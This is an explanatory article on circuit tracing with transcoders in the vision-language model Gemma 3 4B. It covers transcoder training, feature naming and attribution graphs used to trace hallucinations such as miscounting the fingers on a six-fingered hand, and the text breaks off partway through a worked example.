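# Circuit tracing in vision-language models: using transcoders to find the causes of hallucinations and false knowledge

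## What is circuit tracing, and what changes when the model also reads images?

Circuit tracing is a technique for finding why a neural network gave a particular answer. It comes from mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research that tries to explain the computations inside trained networks in terms people can understand. A researcher rewrites part of the network as a large set of units called features, each active on few inputs and ideally representing one concept. The researcher then calculates how strongly the features active on one prompt raised or lowered the activity of later features and how they affected the answer. These influences form a graph, and a circuit is the small part of the graph that accounts for most of the answer.

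Researchers developed circuit tracing for language models that read only text. For example, when the small model Gemma 2 2B completes "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", a trace shows features for Texas becoming active, followed by features that promote the word "Austin". It also shows a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that skips Texas. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe this example in a joint report from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind. Both routes lead to the same word, so we couldn't distinguish them from the output alone.

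In 2026 two groups applied the technique to a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and writes text. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, a picture of a hand with six fingers and the words "The number of fingers in the image is". The model continued with 5. The part that processes images may not have passed on the sixth finger, the model may have received the information but failed to count correctly, or it may have answered from what hands usually look like without counting. We can't tell which from the output, but the right fix depends on the cause. Better image processing would help if the model had failed to see the finger, but not if its answer never depended on the picture.

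### Inside a transformer

Gemma 3 4B is a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) describes a transformer's computation in a form that suits tracing. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model looks up a vector for each one (a list of 2,560 numbers in Gemma 3 4B). The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each with two sublayers, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention moves information between positions, so the vector at "is" can include information from the vector at "fingers". The MLP transforms the vector at each position separately.

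Neither sublayer overwrites the vector. Each computes an update and adds it:

$$x_{\text{mid}} = x_{\text{pre}} + \text{Attention}(x_{\text{pre}},\ \text{vectors at other visible positions})$$

$$x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

The running vector at a position is its residual stream. Because every sublayer only adds to it, its value at any depth is a sum of the original token vector and everything that earlier sublayers wrote there. That sum is what makes tracing feasible, since a researcher can split a later quantity into the shares that came from each earlier contribution. (Gemma also rescales its vectors at several points. The tracing method holds the scale fixed at its value for the prompt under study.)

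After the last layer, the model computes a score, called a logit, for each of the 262,144 tokens in its vocabulary, then converts the logits into probabilities. It picks one token, appends it to the text and runs again, so a trace explains one token at a time. Yang and colleagues had to trace the answer for a picture of a sea otter in two steps, because the animal's name is two tokens long.

### How a picture enters Gemma 3 4B

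A separate network, the vision encoder, first turns each picture into vectors. Gemma 3 uses a version of SigLIP with about 400 million parameters. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) and the configuration in the Gemma documentation's *gm.nn.Gemma3_4B* together describe the steps. The software resizes every picture to 896 by 896 pixels. The encoder divides it into a 64 by 64 grid of 4,096 patches, each 14 by 14 pixels, and runs them through 27 layers. Average pooling then merges each block of four by four neighbouring patches into one vector, leaving 256 vectors.

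These 256 vectors are the image tokens. Each corresponds to a 56-by-56-pixel square, although the encoder's attention has already mixed in information from other parts of the image. The image tokens join the text tokens in the sequence and go through the same 34 layers of the decoder, the part of the model that writes the text.

Yang and colleagues give 34 as both the number of layers and the number of attention heads, which are the units that work in parallel within one attention sublayer. The Gemma documentation lists 34 layers and 8 heads, so they seem to have repeated the layer count by mistake. Their traces don't depend on the number of heads, because the components they replace are the MLPs.

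Some information is lost before the decoder starts. Google DeepMind reports that the fixed resolution can make text unreadable and small objects disappear in pictures that are large or far from square. Its remedy, Pan & Scan, cuts the picture into crops and encodes each one separately. On the pre-trained 4B model, this raised the score on DocVQA, a test of questions about scanned documents, from 72.8 to 81.0, and on InfoVQA, which uses infographics, from 44.1 to 57.0. The language part was the same in both runs, so a fair number of the original errors came from the input it received. Google DeepMind also kept the encoder frozen while training the language part, so this training could not make the encoder pass on details it had been leaving out.

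*Gemma explained* (Ji, 2025) explains that a text token can attend only to positions before it, because the model's task is to predict what comes next, while image tokens attend to one another in both directions. Five of every six layers also limit attention to a window of 1,024 tokens, and the remaining one covers the whole sequence. A single picture with a short question fits inside the window, so the limit hardly matters in that case.

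### Features, and why transcoders suit tracing

Each MLP in Gemma 3 4B has 10,240 neurons, for a total of 348,160 over the 34 layers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains why trying to understand a model by working out what each neuron stands for mostly fails. Neurons are often polysemantic, which means that a single neuron responds to a mixture of unrelated concepts. The likely reason is superposition. A model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons and uses each neuron for many concepts. The model can tolerate this overlap because any one input involves only a few of the concepts, but the overlap makes a single neuron hard for a person to interpret. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) adds that neurons are rarely at exactly zero, so it is hard to say when one is "on".

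Researchers try to undo the mixing by training a second, much wider network on the model's internal vectors and allowing only a few of its units to be active at a time. These units are called features, and many of them respond to something a person can name. For example, Dunefsky and colleagues found a feature in GPT-2 small, an early language model, that responds most to word pieces such as "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", so it seems to respond to Eastern European surnames, mainly Polish ones. Other features are hard to name, and researchers are still some way from the ideal of one feature per concept.

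The older network of this kind is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which learns to rebuild a vector from inside the model using a few active features. These features describe which concepts are present at a given layer and position. A transcoder has almost the same design, but it learns to produce an MLP's output vector from the MLP's input vector, so its features imitate a step of computation.

The difference matters when a trace passes through an MLP. Suppose that an SAE finds a Polish-surname feature before an MLP and another feature after it, and a researcher wants to know whether the first caused the second. The surname feature is a blend of many neurons, each of which responds non-linearly to its input. The researcher can change the surname feature on one prompt and see the effect, but as Dunefsky and colleagues point out, the result holds for that prompt. It doesn't show whether English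 surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether Polish surnames sometimes fail to. With a transcoder in place of the MLP, the direct connection from one feature to a later one at the same position is a fixed number that researchers can compute from the trained weights. The earlier feature's contribution through that connection on a given prompt is this number multiplied by the feature's activation.

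The gain does not seem to make features harder to interpret. Dunefsky and colleagues inspected 50 random features of each kind from a 410-million-parameter model without knowing which was which, and judged 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features interpretable. Replacing an MLP with a transcoder does lose some accuracy, because the transcoder only approximates the MLP. Yang and colleagues record the part of each MLP's output that the transcoder fails to reproduce and enter it in the graph as an unexplained source, so their claim that the replacement maintains "computational equivalence" is too strong.

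### From text to pictures

Dunefsky and colleagues developed an earlier idea, the transcoder, and used it to find circuits in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. In March 2025 Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic published the method in roughly its current form, which centres on the attribution graph. This graph shows how the inputs and features for one prompt add up to produce later features and the output logits. A companion paper by Lindsey and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, in ten investigations of behaviours such as multi-step reasoning and planning. Hanna and colleagues then wrote circuit-tracer, an open library that produces these graphs for models of up to 14 billion parameters.

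Yang and colleagues extended that library to Gemma 3 4B in February 2026, training a transcoder for each of its 34 layers on a mixture of text and images. In May, Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues trained their own set on the same model and compared the traces of correct and hallucinated answers (*Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*, 2026). These two papers are the only direct evidence on vision-language models, and both study a single model that is small by current standards. Related work since then has studied image-processing networks (*Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, 2026) and image generators (*DifFRACT*, 2026).

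Circuit tracing is harder with images than with text. When a feature is active on a text token, the researcher can see which word activated it. An image token has no word attached, and Yang and colleagues call activations on it opaque. To interpret them, they use maps of the vision encoder's attention, which they acknowledge are often hard to read. There are also far more activations to interpret. Their transcoders allow up to 48 active features per position and layer, so the image tokens alone can contribute about 418,000 feature activations. Image tokens also attend to one another in both directions, so a later image position can influence an earlier one, which never happens between text tokens. Yang and colleagues had to adapt the graph to allow for this.

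The trace also starts at a different point. The transcoders replace MLPs in the decoder and leave the vision encoder unchanged, so the graph begins at the 256 image tokens. The graph doesn't show how the encoder processed the sixth finger, because that happens before the image tokens are produced.

### Hallucination and false knowledge

In work on vision-language models, a hallucination is output that the image does not support. "Five", for a picture of six fingers, is one. (Research on text-only models uses the word more broadly, for invented facts of any kind.)

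In the conclusion of their supplement, Yang and colleagues recommend circuits as a tool for debugging hallucinations and "false knowledge", but they do not define false knowledge. A workable definition is a wrong fact or misleading association that the model has learned and that can shape its answer. For example, a model might correctly recognise the Sydney Opera House in a photograph but say that it is in Canberra because of what it learned about the building during training.

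A model of this size probably holds many wrong facts. Google DeepMind reports that Gemma 3 4B scores 4.0 out of 100 on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, while the much larger Gemini 2.0 Pro scores 44.3, though the score alone does not separate wrong answers from refusals. Yet none of the cases that Yang and colleagues trace is a wrong fact like the Opera House example. The closest is a picture of Mars that activated features for rockets and space shuttles, though it showed neither. The model still named the planet correctly, and a link between planets and spacecraft is hardly false, so it could mislead only if it reached the output.

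Both terms can apply to the same answer, because hallucination concerns whether the output matches the image, while false knowledge concerns what the model has learned. Yang and colleagues trace the answer "five" to a learned link between the look of a hand and the number five, which holds for almost every hand but not this one. The picture is enough to show that the answer is a hallucination, but attributing it to the learned link requires evidence about how the model arrived at the answer.

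## How are the model's internal features found and named?

To trace the answer "five" to a learned link between hands and the number, a researcher needs features that stand for hands and for five. A transcoder learns such features while training to imitate an MLP. The features are numbered but not named, so someone then has to work out what each one responds to. A mistake in learning or naming the features carries over into every graph that uses them.

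### How a transcoder computes its features

A transcoder starts from the vector $x$ that enters an MLP, which has 2,560 numbers in Gemma 3 4B. Its encoder turns this vector into a much longer list of feature activations, nearly all of them zero. Yang and colleagues use these steps:

$$a = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad z = \text{TopK}(a,\ k)$$

The matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ has one row of learned weights per feature. Multiplying a row by $x$ and adding the feature's learned constant from $b_{\text{enc}}$ gives the feature's score, which is high when $x$ points in the direction that the feature has come to detect. ReLU turns negative scores into zeros. TopK keeps the $k$ largest scores and sets the rest to zero. The decoder then predicts the MLP's output from the features that remain:

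$$\text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$ has one column per feature. Each active feature multiplies its column by its activation and adds the result to the output.

As an invented example, suppose a transcoder has five features, $k = 2$, no constants, and vectors of two numbers. The input is $(2, 1)$ and the encoder rows are $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$, $(1, 1)$, $(-1, 1)$ and $(0.5, -0.5)$, so the five scores are 2, 1, 3, −1 and 0.5. ReLU changes the −1 to 0. TopK keeps the two largest scores, which are 2 for the first feature and 3 for the third. If their decoder columns are $(0.5, 0)$ and $(0.2, 1)$, the prediction is $2 \times (0.5, 0) + 3 \times (0.2, 1) = (1.6, 3)$. If the real MLP produced $(2, 3)$, the transcoder's error is $(0.4, 0)$.

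Training repeats this on millions of vectors and adjusts the weights to reduce the squared error. It does not reward features for representing something a person can name. Researchers hope that a network limited to a few dozen active features at a time will reduce the error most by having each feature represent one recurring thing, but they have to check afterwards whether it does.

Both groups that have traced how Gemma 3 4B handles pictures measure the fit with the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

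$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\sum_i \lVert y_i - \hat{y}_i \rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert y_i - \bar{y} \rVert^2}$$

Here $y_i$ is the MLP's true output for input $i$, $\hat{y}_i$ is the transcoder's prediction, and $\bar{y}$ is the average output. A perfect transcoder has an FVU of 0, and one that always predicts the average has an FVU of 1. In the invented example, if the squared error averaged 0.2 over many inputs and the squared distance of the true outputs from their mean averaged 4, the FVU would be 0.2/4 = 0.05.

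### Two training runs on the same model

| | Yang and colleagues | Damianos and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Features per layer | 163,840 (64 × 2,560) | 40,960 (16 × 2,560) |
| Active features allowed per position | 48 | 64 |
| Text data | 144,000 passages of 2,048 tokens | 200 million tokens of written tasks (Natural Instructions) |
| Data with pictures | 144,000 captioned ImageNet photographs; 72,000 items from the Cauldron, a collection of 50 question-answering and visual-reasoning datasets | 300 million tokens from COCO (captioned photographs), VQAv2 (questions about photographs) and CLEVR (questions about rendered shapes) |
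| Order of training | One mixture | Text first, then the data with pictures |
| Computing time | 30,000 steps, about 60 hours on eight H100 GPUs | About 7 hours per layer on one A100 GPU |

Yang and colleagues give 64 × 2,560 × 34 as the number of features in each layer's transcoder, but this must be the total for all 34 layers, about 5.57 million. They say they multiply by 34 because the decoder has that many layers, and their learning-rate formula uses only 64 × 2,560. If each transcoder had 5.57 million features, it would have about 28.5 billion weights, and 34 networks of that size would not fit on eight GPUs. Even with 64 × 2,560 features per layer, the transcoders together have around seven times as many weights as the model they are meant to explain.

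Their run used a batch size of 12 for 30,000 steps, or 360,000 examples, which is exactly one pass through the dataset. Most of the training tokens were text. The passages contain about 295 million tokens, while the 216,000 pictures, at 256 image tokens each, come to about 55 million. Damianos and colleagues used a larger share of image data, with 60% of their tokens coming from examples that include a picture.

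With 64 active features, Damianos and colleagues reached an FVU of 0.049 averaged over the layers, meaning their transcoders left just under 5% of the variance in the MLP outputs unexplained. Allowing 32 features gave 0.051, and allowing 128 gave 0.049 again. Allowing 256 raised it to 0.054, even though more features should make the fit easier. That run may have trained less well. Replacing TopK with an older sparsity method, a penalty on total activation, gave 0.078.

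They also trained an SAE on the same MLP outputs, and it reached 0.048. The SAE's task is easier because its input is the same vector it must produce. The transcoder did only 0.001 worse, which is a small sacrifice for features that support tracing.

*DifFRACT* compares transcoders and SAEs under more closely matched conditions in FLUX.1[schnell], a network that generates pictures from text. At each of three depths, and separately for the network's text and image streams, it compares three transcoders with three SAEs of the same architecture and training setup. In all six settings, the transcoders did as well as the SAEs or slightly better for the same average number of active features. FLUX builds a picture over several steps, and its transcoders take the current step as an extra input. Without this input, the text-stream transcoders make twice the error or need several times as many active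 features. The comparison with SAEs makes it less likely that the near-tie on Gemma was a fluke of one training run, but FLUX is a very different kind of model.

A low FVU also doesn't guarantee that a transcoder keeps what matters for the answer. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, tried a cruder replacement on Gemma 3 4B, keeping only the most active neurons of an MLP and correcting the result with a trained linear map. This reconstructed the MLP's output much less accurately than transcoders did, yet the model's next-token probabilities stayed closer to the original. Some of what a transcoder learns to reproduce therefore seems to make little difference to what the model writes, and we can tell little from an FVU like 0.049 about whether the missing 5% includes something the answer depended on.

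### What training on pictures changed

Yang and colleagues trained one set of transcoders on text alone and another on both text and pictures. The second set had a lower fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) at every layer. The gap was largest in the middle of the network, around layer 15, and narrowed towards the top. They take this as a sign that visual features make the model's representations easier to explain, and that the middle layers are where the model combines information from the picture and the text.

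The comparison doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because Yang and colleagues scored each set on the kind of data it had trained on. The FVU could fall even if the features were no better. Image tokens may be easier to predict, since many squares of a typical photograph resemble their neighbours. Mixing two kinds of data can also increase the spread of the outputs around their average, which enlarges the FVU's denominator and lowers the FVU even if the errors stay the same size. Scoring both sets on the same image tokens would settle the question. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their figures don't directly measure performance on unfamiliar data.

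SAIL Lab's *MedGemma Circuit Tools* gives an idea of how much worse a transcoder can perform on such data. It contains two transcoders for MedGemma 4B, a medical version of the same model, both trained on the text of radiology reports. At layer 17, the unexplained share was 0.4% on radiology reports and 11.6% on general text from Wikipedia. At layer 29, it rose from 0.2% to 3.9%. These increases come from switching between two kinds of English text, so the share might well be higher still on image tokens, which SAIL Lab says it has not tested.

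The same uncertainty applies to the largest public set of transcoders for this family of models. *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes this Google release, which covers every layer of every Gemma 3 model from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The team trained the transcoders on text similar to Gemma 3's own training text, then adapted the versions for chat models using user prompts from two public collections and responses written by Gemma. They don't mention training on images. The 4B transcoders can run on image tokens, which are vectors of the same size as text tokens, but there is no published evidence that the features they produce there can be trusted. Researchers tracing visual errors therefore can't rely on these ready-made features, which is a good argument for the expensive training that Yang and colleagues and Damianos and colleagues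 undertook.

Training on pictures still left some features dead. Yang and colleagues call a feature dead if its activation stays below a minimum for a long stretch of training, and alive again if it later becomes active. They tried 32, 64 and 128 times as many features as the vector has numbers, and the share of dead features depended heavily on this multiple. Early layers, such as layer 3, had many more dead features than middle layers, such as layer 15.

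They suggest two possible causes. The early layers may hold densely overlapping vectors from the vision encoder that are hard to separate, or these layers may need far more features than the transcoder has. They propose that a transcoder without enough room for specific features relies on a small group of general ones and leaves the rest unused, which would explain why a layer that needs more features has so many idle. Nobody has tested either explanation.

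Whatever the cause, the problem affects the layers where the picture first acts on the language model. Yang and colleagues found some readable features there, for digits and textures, but write that they lack a mature method for extracting colours, patterns and other low-level details from these layers. If an error starts with such a detail, for example the outline of a sixth finger, its first traces in the language model may have no usable name.

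Layer 11's training curve differed from those of the surrounding layers, and its features were harder to interpret. Yang and colleagues attribute this to its global attention, which covers the whole sequence, unlike the local attention of its neighbours. That can't be the full explanation, because about five of the 34 layers have global attention, and it doesn't explain why layer 11 in particular stood out. Most of the visual examples are also short enough for global and local layers to reach the same tokens, so the difference would matter only in the long text passages.

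### From a numbered unit to a name

Researchers usually name a feature by running many examples through the model, collecting those that activate the feature most strongly, and looking for what they have in common. Yang and colleagues used 18,000 ImageNet pictures, 10,000 items from the Cauldron and 10,000 text passages. For each feature they also recorded how often it was active, how strongly on average, and at which positions.

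Image tokens don't correspond to words, so Yang and colleagues used attention-rollout maps to estimate which parts of the picture each token's information came from. In the last few attention layers of the encoder, they kept the heads that focused on the fewest positions. They averaged those heads' attention weights, added a link from each position to itself to represent what the residual stream carries forward, and multiplied the results across layers. For example, suppose square A of the image draws 30% of its attention from square B in the last layer, and square B drew half of its own from square C in the layer before. The method then attributes 15% of square A to square C by that route. This produces a greyscale map for each image token, which the researcher lays over the picture.

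According to Yang and colleagues, the rollout maps sometimes fail to pick out the relevant region or give any useful context. The team left them unprocessed so that the annotators would have the raw information. Cleaner maps would still not distinguish between features on the same image token, because up to 48 features can be active on a token and they all share its map. The map shows which part of the picture the token drew on, but not whether a given feature responds to the shape, colour or number of objects there. Finding that out requires comparing many pictures.

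When the general collection left a feature unclear, Yang and colleagues gathered 20 to 100 pictures from the internet related to the one they were tracing. For their trace of a sea otter, 30 more photographs of sea otters made the features considerably easier to interpret, with almost no extra work. This method could also lead researchers to misname a feature, a risk the paper doesn't discuss. If a researcher adds 30 photographs of sea otters to the collection, a feature for wet brown fur is likely to have sea otters among its top examples, and "sea otter" will look like the right name. Adding otherwise similar pictures of beavers and wet dogs would show whether the feature responds differently to sea otters.

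Some features are hard to name even with good examples. In a task such as adding numbers shown in a picture, a feature that is active when the answer is 3 might help compute the answer or only represent it afterward. Yang and colleagues say they find these cases difficult to distinguish. The difference matters a great deal for debugging, because the right repair depends on whether the feature helped produce a wrong answer or only represented it.

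After naming individual features, human experts group those that seem to serve the same function into a single node, then add up the influences between groups to get the circuit's links. This also reduces repetition, since the graphs contain many visual features that are almost duplicates. Yang and colleagues do not report checking whether a second person, working independently, would choose the same names or groups.

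Recording activations for the roughly 1,000 features in one graph took 20 hours on an H100 GPU. The attention maps for 28,000 pictures took about two hours more and filled 2 terabytes, though later traces can reuse them. Tools for text models usually analyse every feature in advance, but Yang and colleagues analysed only those that appeared in a given graph. They explain that a paragraph of a few hundred tokens can contain hundreds of useful examples, almost one per word, whereas the 256 tokens of a plain photograph may provide no more information than a single word. Each picture also has to pass through the vision encoder.

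### Automatic labels

Software can automate much of this work for text. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) presents a library for cross-layer transcoders, whose features write to later layers as well as their own. The library runs a large body of text, for example 10 million tokens, through the model, keeps each feature's strongest examples, and uses a language model to describe what they share. It can divide the features among several machines. Draye and colleagues demonstrate it on GPT-2 and on Llama 3.2 1B, training 65,536 features for each of Llama's 16 layers. They evaluate speed, storage and reconstruction quality, but not how often the descriptions are right.

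McDougall and colleagues do test their descriptions. A language model first reads passages where a feature is active and passages where it isn't, and writes an explanation. It then uses that explanation to sort new passages into active and inactive. A vague or mistaken description fails because it doesn't predict the new cases. In the 1B model, they found that SAE features active on fewer inputs tended to be slightly easier to explain. A similar test could be done with pictures, and would be a useful check on the names that Yang and colleagues assigned by eye.

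A description can predict when a feature is active and still miss what it does. *Probe prompting* addresses this by comparing a feature's behavior across several related sentences. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) start from a sentence such as "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" and have a language model write four or five variations. On the original sentence, one feature in Gemma 2 2B was most active on "is", which suggests that it detects that word. Across the other sentences it peaked on "is", "the" and "as", in each case just before the word "capital". The feature therefore seems to make the model say "capital", and the software named it accordingly. The software uses fixed rules to sort features into types in this way, then merges those with the same type and name.

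Birardi and Paulo then tested the groups by suppressing the features for one state and strengthening those for Texas, to see whether the model would name Austin as the capital. This worked for 40 of the 49 other states with automatic groups for Texas, 38 with groups that people had labelled, and none with randomly chosen features. The human labels covered only the Dallas sentence, so both versions used automatic groups for the state being replaced, and the comparison tested only the labels for one graph. Success also varied by subject, with swaps working in 77.8% of cases for book authors but only 18.9% for painters' first names.

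Applying probe prompting to images would require sets of images that differ in one respect. For the six-fingered hand, these might show the same hand with four, five and six fingers, and six pencils on the same background. A feature that stayed active for every hand should be named differently from one whose activation varied with the number of fingers or pencils. Such images are harder to produce than sentences, although image editing has made the task much easier.

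The closest existing work on automatically labeling visual features deals with the vision encoder. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) uses SAEs to extract features from the encoders of two vision-language models, Gemma 3 and InternVL3-14B. The 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 writes the explanations for the Gemma features, based on the five pictures that activate a feature most, the effect of artificially changing the feature, or both. This could help with the part of the computation that circuit tracing leaves out, but it doesn't name the transcoder features in the language part, where Yang and colleagues do their tracing.

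### Does a feature stand for one concept?

A label like "hand" is misleading if the feature also responds to several unrelated things. Damianos and colleagues tested for this with 10,000 samples from Flickr30K, a collection of captioned photographs. They counted on how many of 2,413 different tokens each feature was active:

| Tokens on which a feature was active | Number of features |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4 |
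| 2–20 | 14,903 |
| 21–100 | 21,045 |
| 101–500 | 3,762 |
| 501–2,412 | 1,201 |
| All 2,413 | 45 |

Just over half of the 40,960 features were active on 21 to 100 tokens. Damianos and colleagues conclude that single-concept features are rare and that the model represents information through overlapping sets of features. They also found that rare tokens activated more features per layer than common ones (49.4 compared with 35.4), possibly because the model uses larger combinations of features to represent unusual things.

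Requiring a feature to be active on only one token is too strict a test of whether it represents one concept. A feature for dogs should respond to "dog", "dogs", "puppy" and "terrier". Many concepts, such as the sea otter, also have names that span several tokens. Attention spreads information along the sentence, so a feature for a beach scene could be active on "sand", "towel" and even "the". The feature that Birardi and Paulo named for making the model say "capital" would fail the test because it is active on three different small words, even though it has one function. Of the four types of feature in their scheme, only one is tied to a single word.

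The count also gives weak activations the same weight as strong ones. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that activation strength matters, at least for neurons. They measured how well a feature's or neuron's examples could be distinguished from others. Individual neurons did about as well as transcoder features when the examples came only from the strongest activations, but noticeably worse when they came from the whole range. A unit can therefore have a clear meaning when it is highly active but not when it is barely active, and a test that ignores strength will miss that meaning.

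The 45 features in the table that were always active can't be concept detectors, because no ordinary concept applies to every word of every caption. The 1,201 that were active on more than a fifth of the tokens are doubtful. They make up only 3% of the dictionary, but they will appear in far more than 3% of traces because they are active so often. Adding a training penalty for features that are active too often can reduce the problem. McDougall and colleagues used such a penalty to eliminate every SAE feature that was active more than 10% of the time.

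A test by Shabalin and Piotrowski with 1,500 two-word phrases gives better evidence for specific features. For 75.6% of the phrases, the transcoder feature that best predicted the phrase was active on it in the example that activated the feature most strongly. The figure for single neurons was close to zero. Transcoders seem to pick out some narrow concepts that no neuron represents alone, though the test covered only text, where a phrase has clear boundaries. No comparable test exists for the visual features in Gemma's language part.

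Their paper also questions whether the features belong to the model or to the transcoder. They compared transcoder features with the neurons of the original MLPs and found that many features were near-copies of a single neuron, responding to similar inputs and having similar effects on the output. In the later layers of Gemma 3 4B, these near-copies accounted for more than half of all feature activations. This qualifies the usual argument for transcoders, which assumes that single neurons mix too many concepts to be interpreted.

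Shabalin and Piotrowski trained transcoders of several sizes at layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, then trained them again from a different random start. The features that were near-copies of neurons were also the ones that tended to reappear. With about 32,000 features, close to the size Damianos and colleagues used, about 9,800 had a strong match in the second run, and 7,600 of those were near-copies. With about 128,000 features, nearer to the size Yang and colleagues used, only 16,500 had a match, so most of the features were different in the second run.

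A feature that doesn't recur across training runs can still be useful. Two runs might divide the same information differently, and interventions can show whether a given feature affects the answer. But a name such as "the visual concept of a hand" then describes only one possible division of the computation, and another run might have separate features for palms and fingertips. The early layers, where the picture enters, have few near-copies of neurons, so their features may be the least likely to recur. Neither group working on Gemma's visual features reports training a second set of transcoders to check whether its traces would be the same.

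## How is an answer traced back to the picture?

Once the features have names, a researcher can work out which of them led to a particular answer. A trace covers one prompt and one output token, such as the "5" that Gemma 3 4B wrote after the picture of a six-fingered hand. Yang and colleagues use Ameisen and colleagues' algorithm for text, adapted for pictures. The algorithm rewrites the model so that each feature influences others through simple multiplication, then calculates these influences and discards the weak ones.

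### Rebuilding the model for one prompt

The software first runs the original model on the picture and the text. It records the vectors that enter and leave each MLP, the attention weights, and the factors by which the model rescales its vectors. It then chooses which outputs to explain. The circuit-tracer library takes the most likely next tokens until their probabilities add up to 0.95 or it has ten tokens. Yang and colleagues use the same limits.

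Hanna and colleagues explain that the library can also trace the difference between two logits. For the six-fingered hand, tracing the logit for "5" minus the logit for "6" would show directly what made the model prefer the wrong number. Yang and colleagues don't report trying this.

Next, the software swaps every MLP for its transcoder. If nothing else is changed, the result is the replacement model, in which small errors accumulate from layer to layer. Ameisen and colleagues built one for an 18-layer text model, and their largest version matched the original's most likely next token on only about half of the test prompts. They used cross-layer transcoders, which did better on this test than per-layer transcoders, the kind Yang and colleagues trained.

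A trace needs a closer match, so the software adds back what each transcoder missed:

$$e(x) = \text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)$$

The result is the local replacement model, which gives the same logits as the original model on this prompt. A different picture would need different corrections. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and diverges from it elsewhere. They also warn that two models can produce identical outputs by different mechanisms.

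The last step is to freeze the parts of the model that are still non-linear. Attention first calculates how much information each position should take from the others, which gives the attention pattern, and then moves information according to that pattern. Calculating the pattern is non-linear, but moving the information is linear once the pattern is fixed. The software therefore holds the pattern and the rescaling factors at their recorded values. Doubling what a feature writes at one position then doubles what it contributes at another. The drawback is that the graph shows what information attention moved but not why.

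### Calculating the influences

The attribution graph has four kinds of node: the embeddings (the vectors with which the tokens enter the decoder), the active features, the error nodes and the output logits. An edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ gives the amount that $s$ directly added to or subtracted from $t$. When both are features, its value is:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad w_{s \to t} = f_{\text{dec}}^{(s)\top}\, J_{s \to t}\, f_{\text{enc}}^{(t)}$$

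Here $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ is the virtual weight, the strength of the connection on this prompt. The decoder vector $f_{\text{dec}}^{(s)}$ is what the source writes to the residual stream per unit of activation. The encoder vector $f_{\text{enc}}^{(t)}$ is the direction the target detects. The frozen Jacobian $J_{s \to t}$ is a matrix that describes how a vector written at the source's layer and position changes on its way to the target.

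Ameisen and colleagues write this matrix as a sum over all the routes from source to target. At each layer, a vector can stay unchanged at its position in the residual stream, or an attention head can carry it to another position. The head multiplies the vector by the frozen attention weight between the two positions and by a fixed matrix learned in training. If two features are at the same position, one route stays in the residual stream throughout, which gives the fixed connection between features that makes transcoders convenient. If one feature is on an image token and the other is on a word, every route between them must use attention at least once.

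None of these routes passes through another transcoder. If the source affects the target by activating a third feature, that influence appears in the graph as two edges, one into the third feature and one out of it.

The edges into a feature sum to its pre-activation, which is its score before ReLU and TopK. The residual stream is the sum of what the embeddings, earlier features and errors added to it, and the pre-activation is the dot product of that sum with the feature's encoder vector. The dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products, so the pre-activation splits into separate terms, and each edge is one of them.

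Yang and colleagues describe this sum as exact, but their transcoders add learned constants, which have no node in the graph as they describe it. They also run the calculation in bfloat16, a number format that saves memory by keeping only two or three significant digits, which introduces small rounding errors.

The incoming edges explain how a feature reached its score, but *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* notes that this score becomes the feature's activation only if TopK keeps it. That also depends on the scores of competing features.

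The software calculates all of a target's incoming edges together. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) describes how it starts from the target's encoder vector and makes one backward pass through the frozen model, which gives the target's sensitivity to every earlier location. It then multiplies these sensitivities by what each source wrote to get the edges. For a logit, the software starts from the vector the model uses to score the logit's token, minus the average of these vectors over the whole vocabulary. Subtracting the average removes anything that raises all the logits equally, because an equal increase doesn't change the probabilities.

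### A worked example

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a "hand" feature is active at 4.0 on an image token, and a "five" feature is active at the last word of the prompt. The hand feature's decoder vector is (2, 1). One attention head gives the image token a weight of 0.25 and otherwise copies the vector unchanged, so each unit of the hand feature's activation adds (0.5, 0.25) at the last word. The five feature's encoder vector is (0.5, 1). The virtual weight is $0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.25 \times 1 = 0.5$, so the hand feature contributes $4.0 \times 0.5 = 2.0$ to the five feature's input.

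The image embedding also contributes 0.6 directly to the five feature, and an error node contributes 0.3. With no learned constants, the five feature's score is $2.0 + 0.6 + 0.3 = 2.9$. If that score is among the 48 highest at that layer and position, the feature's activation is also 2.9.

To complete the graph, suppose that the hand feature gets its whole score from the image embedding. The five feature has a virtual weight of 2.0 to the logit for "5", so it contributes 5.8, and the image embedding contributes 1.45 to the logit directly. Dividing each edge by the total entering its target gives the shares in the last column:

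| Edge | Contribution | Share of the target's input |
|---|---|---|
| Image embedding → hand | 4.0 | 1.00 |
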